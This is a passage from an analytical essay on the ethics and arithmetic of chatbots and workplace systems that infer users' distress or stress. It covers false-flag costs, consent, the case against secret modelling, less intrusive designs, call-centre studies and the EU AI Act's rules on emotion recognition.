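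Even that limit is too high, because someone who hides her despair from a chatbot also loses any comfort its ordinary replies would have given her. If each of the 300 people who hide their despair loses the equivalent of 20 units, the limit falls further, to 0.092.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the example | People found | Wrong flags | Highest acceptable cost per user |
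|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 9,985 | 0.125 |
| A fifth of those at risk hide | 1,080 | 9,985 | 0.098 |
| Half of those at risk hide | 675 | 9,985 | 0.058 |
| Specificity is 95 per cent | 1,350 | 49,925 | 0.085 |
| Finding someone is worth 10 wrong flags | 1,350 | 9,985 | 0.004 |
| Modelling adds only a fifth of the finds and wrong flags | 270 | 1,997 | 0.025 |

The value of finding someone matters most. If it is worth less than about 7.4 wrong flags, the system does more harm than good even if nobody minds being observed. Finding someone doesn't always save her life, so a find is worth only a fraction of a life saved. If saving a life is worth 10,000 wrong flags, and the chatbot's response saves one in every 100 people it finds, each find is worth 100 wrong flags. If it saves one in 1,000, each find is worth 10, and the case for modelling almost disappears. We can't tell from the existing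 trials which figure is closer to the truth.

The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, because a chatbot can respond to an explicit statement about suicide in the same conversation without keeping any record. The benefits of continuous modelling should include only the people whom such a chatbot would have missed. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent covers users who showed explicit signs, and a chatbot could recognise many of them without records of earlier conversations.

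Wrong flags also accumulate. If each week the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the users who aren't at risk, chosen at random, about 41 per cent of all such users would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime novelists or users with a dark sense of humour, so fewer people would be affected.

### Small costs to many people

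The calculation weighs slight discomfort, added up across a million people, against the rescue of a few. Some philosophers reject adding up harms this way. T. M. Scanlon (1998) imagined a technician who is trapped in a television station and receives painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for everyone watching. Scanlon argued that the station should rescue him at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

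On this view, mild unease among users could never outweigh a suicide, so the limit of 0.125 would be irrelevant. The view would also justify almost any surveillance that saved one life and only slightly annoyed everyone else. Privacy advocates who dislike calculations that set such a limit should therefore be careful about rejecting them, since the usual alternative favours more monitoring.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross defends adding up small costs by pointing to speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, yet most people accept a higher one for convenience. Part of the reason may be that nobody knows in advance who will die, and everyone gets to drive faster. Users of a system that models their mental state similarly share both the nuisance and some chance of being rescued.

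But modelling can also do serious harm. A wrong flag that produces a helpline banner is a nuisance, while one that sends the police to someone's door can be traumatic. If one wrong flag in 100 led to a police visit, about 100 people a week would be visited needlessly. If each visit did as much harm as 500 ordinary wrong flags, the limit would drop from 0.125 to about 0.075. Scanlon's argument does not justify ignoring these people, because their losses are serious too.

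It seems reasonable to add up mild harms when everyone stands to gain, but to count serious harms separately. Someone could accept the average effect and still think 100 needless police visits a week are too many. A company could report, for example, how many people it probably helped, how many it seriously harmed by mistake, and how much the remaining users minded being observed.

### What consent changes

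Consent can affect the balance of costs and benefits as well as the ethics of observation. The workplace studies suggest that people tend to mind monitoring less when they have some control over it. People also differ in how much they stand to gain. Under the example's other assumptions, someone with a 2 per cent chance of being at risk in a given week benefits as long as the cost of being observed is less than 1.79 units. Someone with a 0.01 per cent chance loses slightly even if she doesn't mind being observed at all.

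If people roughly know their own risk, letting them opt in will concentrate the modelling on those it helps. Suppose a fifth of users opt in, including half of those at risk. The system then finds 675 people and wrongly flags about 1,990. The highest acceptable cost rises to 0.33 units per modelled user, but the system misses another 675 people it could have found by modelling everyone.

The better arrangement depends on how much people mind being modelled. In this example, asking people to opt in does more good than modelling everyone once the average cost exceeds about 0.074 units. Consent would probably also lower the cost for those who agree, which favours opting in. But some people who need help may not opt in, because they don't foresee a crisis or because they feel they don't deserve help. A company could reach more of them by asking every new user to choose, instead of leaving the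 option in a settings menu.

Agreement to be monitored counts for less when people have a lot to lose by refusing. The call-centre worker had to sign a consent form to keep his job, and signing it did not make the monitoring any less unpleasant.

### The case for not telling users

If knowing about the modelling is what upsets people, a company might conclude that it would be kinder to say nothing. The argument has three premises:

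1. Users suffer from being observed only if they know or suspect that it is happening.
2. A system can help them just as much without their knowledge.
3. If two systems help equally, the company should choose the one that causes less suffering.

According to the theories of observation effects, a perfectly hidden system upsets nobody, but users may find out about a system that was meant to be secret. Suppose that telling users about the system causes each of them 0.05 units of harm a week, or 2.6 over a year, and that users who aren't told have a one in five chance of finding out within the year. Secrecy then causes less expected harm only if finding out harms the average user by less than 13 units. The harm could easily be greater, because users would learn both that the system had modelled them and that the company had hidden it.

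The argument for secrecy also undermines itself if companies adopt it openly. Once people know that chatbot makers consider secrecy kinder, they have reason to suspect every chatbot of modeling them, including those that don't. The anxiety that secrecy was supposed to prevent would then spread to more users.

A hidden system can help people without their knowledge by giving more careful answers, but many of the most useful responses, such as alerting a friend, would reveal it. It also depends on people continuing to write honestly, which requires trust. If half of those at risk start to hide their mental state once they learn about the system, the highest acceptable cost falls from 0.125 to 0.058, and it may not recover when the company apologises.

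The premise that the company should minimise suffering leaves out people's right to decide who knows about their feelings. Someone who secretly films strangers in a changing room wrongs them even if they never find out. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that people are manipulated when they can't see the reasons behind an influence on them. She contrasts Iago, who hides his reasons from Othello, with a friend who tells you he wants to help you exercise and then invites you for a run. Manipulation can result from carelessness, so even a well-meaning company could manipulate its users.

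Defenders of secrecy could reply that a suicidal person would want help and would have agreed if asked. Farina accepts that software may do good by steering people away from emotions they can't control, when they would prefer such help. Doctors likewise treat unconscious patients without asking, but they presume consent because they can't ask, whereas a chatbot company can ask every user when she signs up. The company loses little by asking if nearly everyone would agree, and it has no basis for presuming consent if many would refuse.

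A company could explain the modelling clearly at the start, let users look up what it has inferred, and otherwise avoid reminding them that they are being modelled. In the Swiss experiment, reminders about data tracking made people slightly less comfortable with sharing their opinions, so a notice in every conversation could cause some of the harm that openness is meant to reduce.

### Designs that lower the cost

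Developers can also change how much observation a given benefit requires:

| Design | What users gain | What the system may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Infers only when the user asks | Little sense of being watched | People in danger who don't ask |
| Discards the result after each conversation | No growing record | Warning signs spread over several weeks |
| Shows the result to the user first | A chance to correct it | Accuracy, if the result changes how she feels |
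| Uses less intrusive signals | A private face, voice and pulse | Information that only those signals carry |

Discarding results may reduce accuracy less than expected. When Krzemińska and colleagues averaged each model's four scores, the number of measures that met their standard in all three models rose from 31 to 89. A system can therefore get a steadier estimate by analysing the same conversation several times, without relying on last month's results. All three models gave nearly identical values on only 19 of those 89 measures, so if a company switches to a new model, a user's stored record could show a jump in distress that never happened.

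A system that shows users its results can first ask them how they feel. Howell and colleagues built a web form that did this. For about a week, participants described their feelings, took a photo of themselves, and then saw which emotions a commercial program detected in it. Participants noticed that the program repeated some mistakes. Shimgekar and colleagues instructed their chatbot to prioritize the user's own account when it conflicted with the ring's data.

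Such conflicts are common, and neither side has to be wrong. *When Feeling and Physiology Diverge* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who do emotional labour and used short exercises to manage stress. Participants recognised that their felt stress and their bodily stress could change differently after an exercise. If Ruth's watch displayed "your pulse is less variable than usual", its measurements would support the message, and she could decide for herself whether she was stressed.

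The best evidence on less intrusive signals comes from *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a month-long study of 18 agents at a South Korean city's call centre. The agents rated their stress after each call, and the researchers tried to predict the ratings from call records, wristbands, air sensors and the movements of a tablet beside the keyboard. The call records, which included how long a call lasted, whether it was a complaint, and how much the agent typed about it, were the most useful. The researchers didn't analyse recordings of the agents' voices.

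One of the researchers overstates the case in NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*, the university's account of the study, by saying that the call log reveals more "than a wearable ever could". The wristbands recorded heart rate variability, a major sign of stress, only during sleep, so a better device might have revealed more. Leaving out the call records also made the predictions only slightly worse.

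None of the predictions were very good. Given one stressful call and one calm one, the best model would pick out the stressful one 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By a rough calculation, a model like this could detect about 64 per cent of stressful calls while wrongly flagging 36 per cent of calm ones. Since 32 per cent of the calls were stressful, about 45 per cent of the calls it flagged would be stressful. The equivalent figure in the suicide example is only 12 per cent, even though that system is far more accurate, because suicidal users are much rarer than stressful calls.

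A stress flag that is wrong more than half the time might be accurate enough for offering a call-center agent a two-minute break, but not for judging her work. Lee and colleagues recommend that only the agent see her own results, and that managers see only combined figures, which could reveal an understaffed shift or a type of call that wears everyone out. An agent could also choose to send a message that she needs a short break, without revealing her stress estimate. Lee and colleagues advise starting with call records and adding sensors only if the sensors make new kinds of help possible.

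Less intrusive signals do not necessarily make the inference less intrusive. A call-center agent may not mind that her employer already keeps records of her calls, but she may still mind if it uses them to estimate her stress. This monitoring is also harder to avoid than a wristband she can take off, because she can't do her job without creating call records.

In interviews, 12 call-centre agents mentioned benefits from rating their own stress. Five said it made them more aware of their feelings in the moment, and three said it helped them prepare for the next call. They had been paid to take part and may have wanted to be polite. Still, a call centre could offer self-rating without inferring anything, and managers should judge any more elaborate system against it.

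### What the EU AI Act bans and requires

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of biometric data to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this exception is narrow, and employers can't use it to justify general stress monitoring or software for detecting burnout.

The ban doesn't stop a call centre from inferring an agent's stress from the length of her calls and notes, because these are not biometric data. It gives workers less protection against inferences from the signals that Lee and colleagues consider less intrusive, although data protection law still applies.

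Outside work and education, companies may use emotion recognition based on biometric data, but since 2 August 2026 they have had to inform the people exposed to it. The EU postponed several other parts of the AI Act this year, but HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* reports that the broader transparency duties kept their original date. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the delay does not apply to companies whose AI systems interact directly with people.

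The Act classes both emotion recognition and software that evaluates workers as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight, and employers must tell staff before using these systems. These obligations were due to begin in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they now start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that members approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

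The Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly don't cover chatbots that infer distress from text, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data. Providers of these chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to say that it estimates users' moods. If Ruth lived in the EU and told a voice assistant that she couldn't see the point of any of it, a company that inferred despair from her tone would have to tell her that it uses emotion recognition software, but this duty wouldn't apply if she typed the same sentence.
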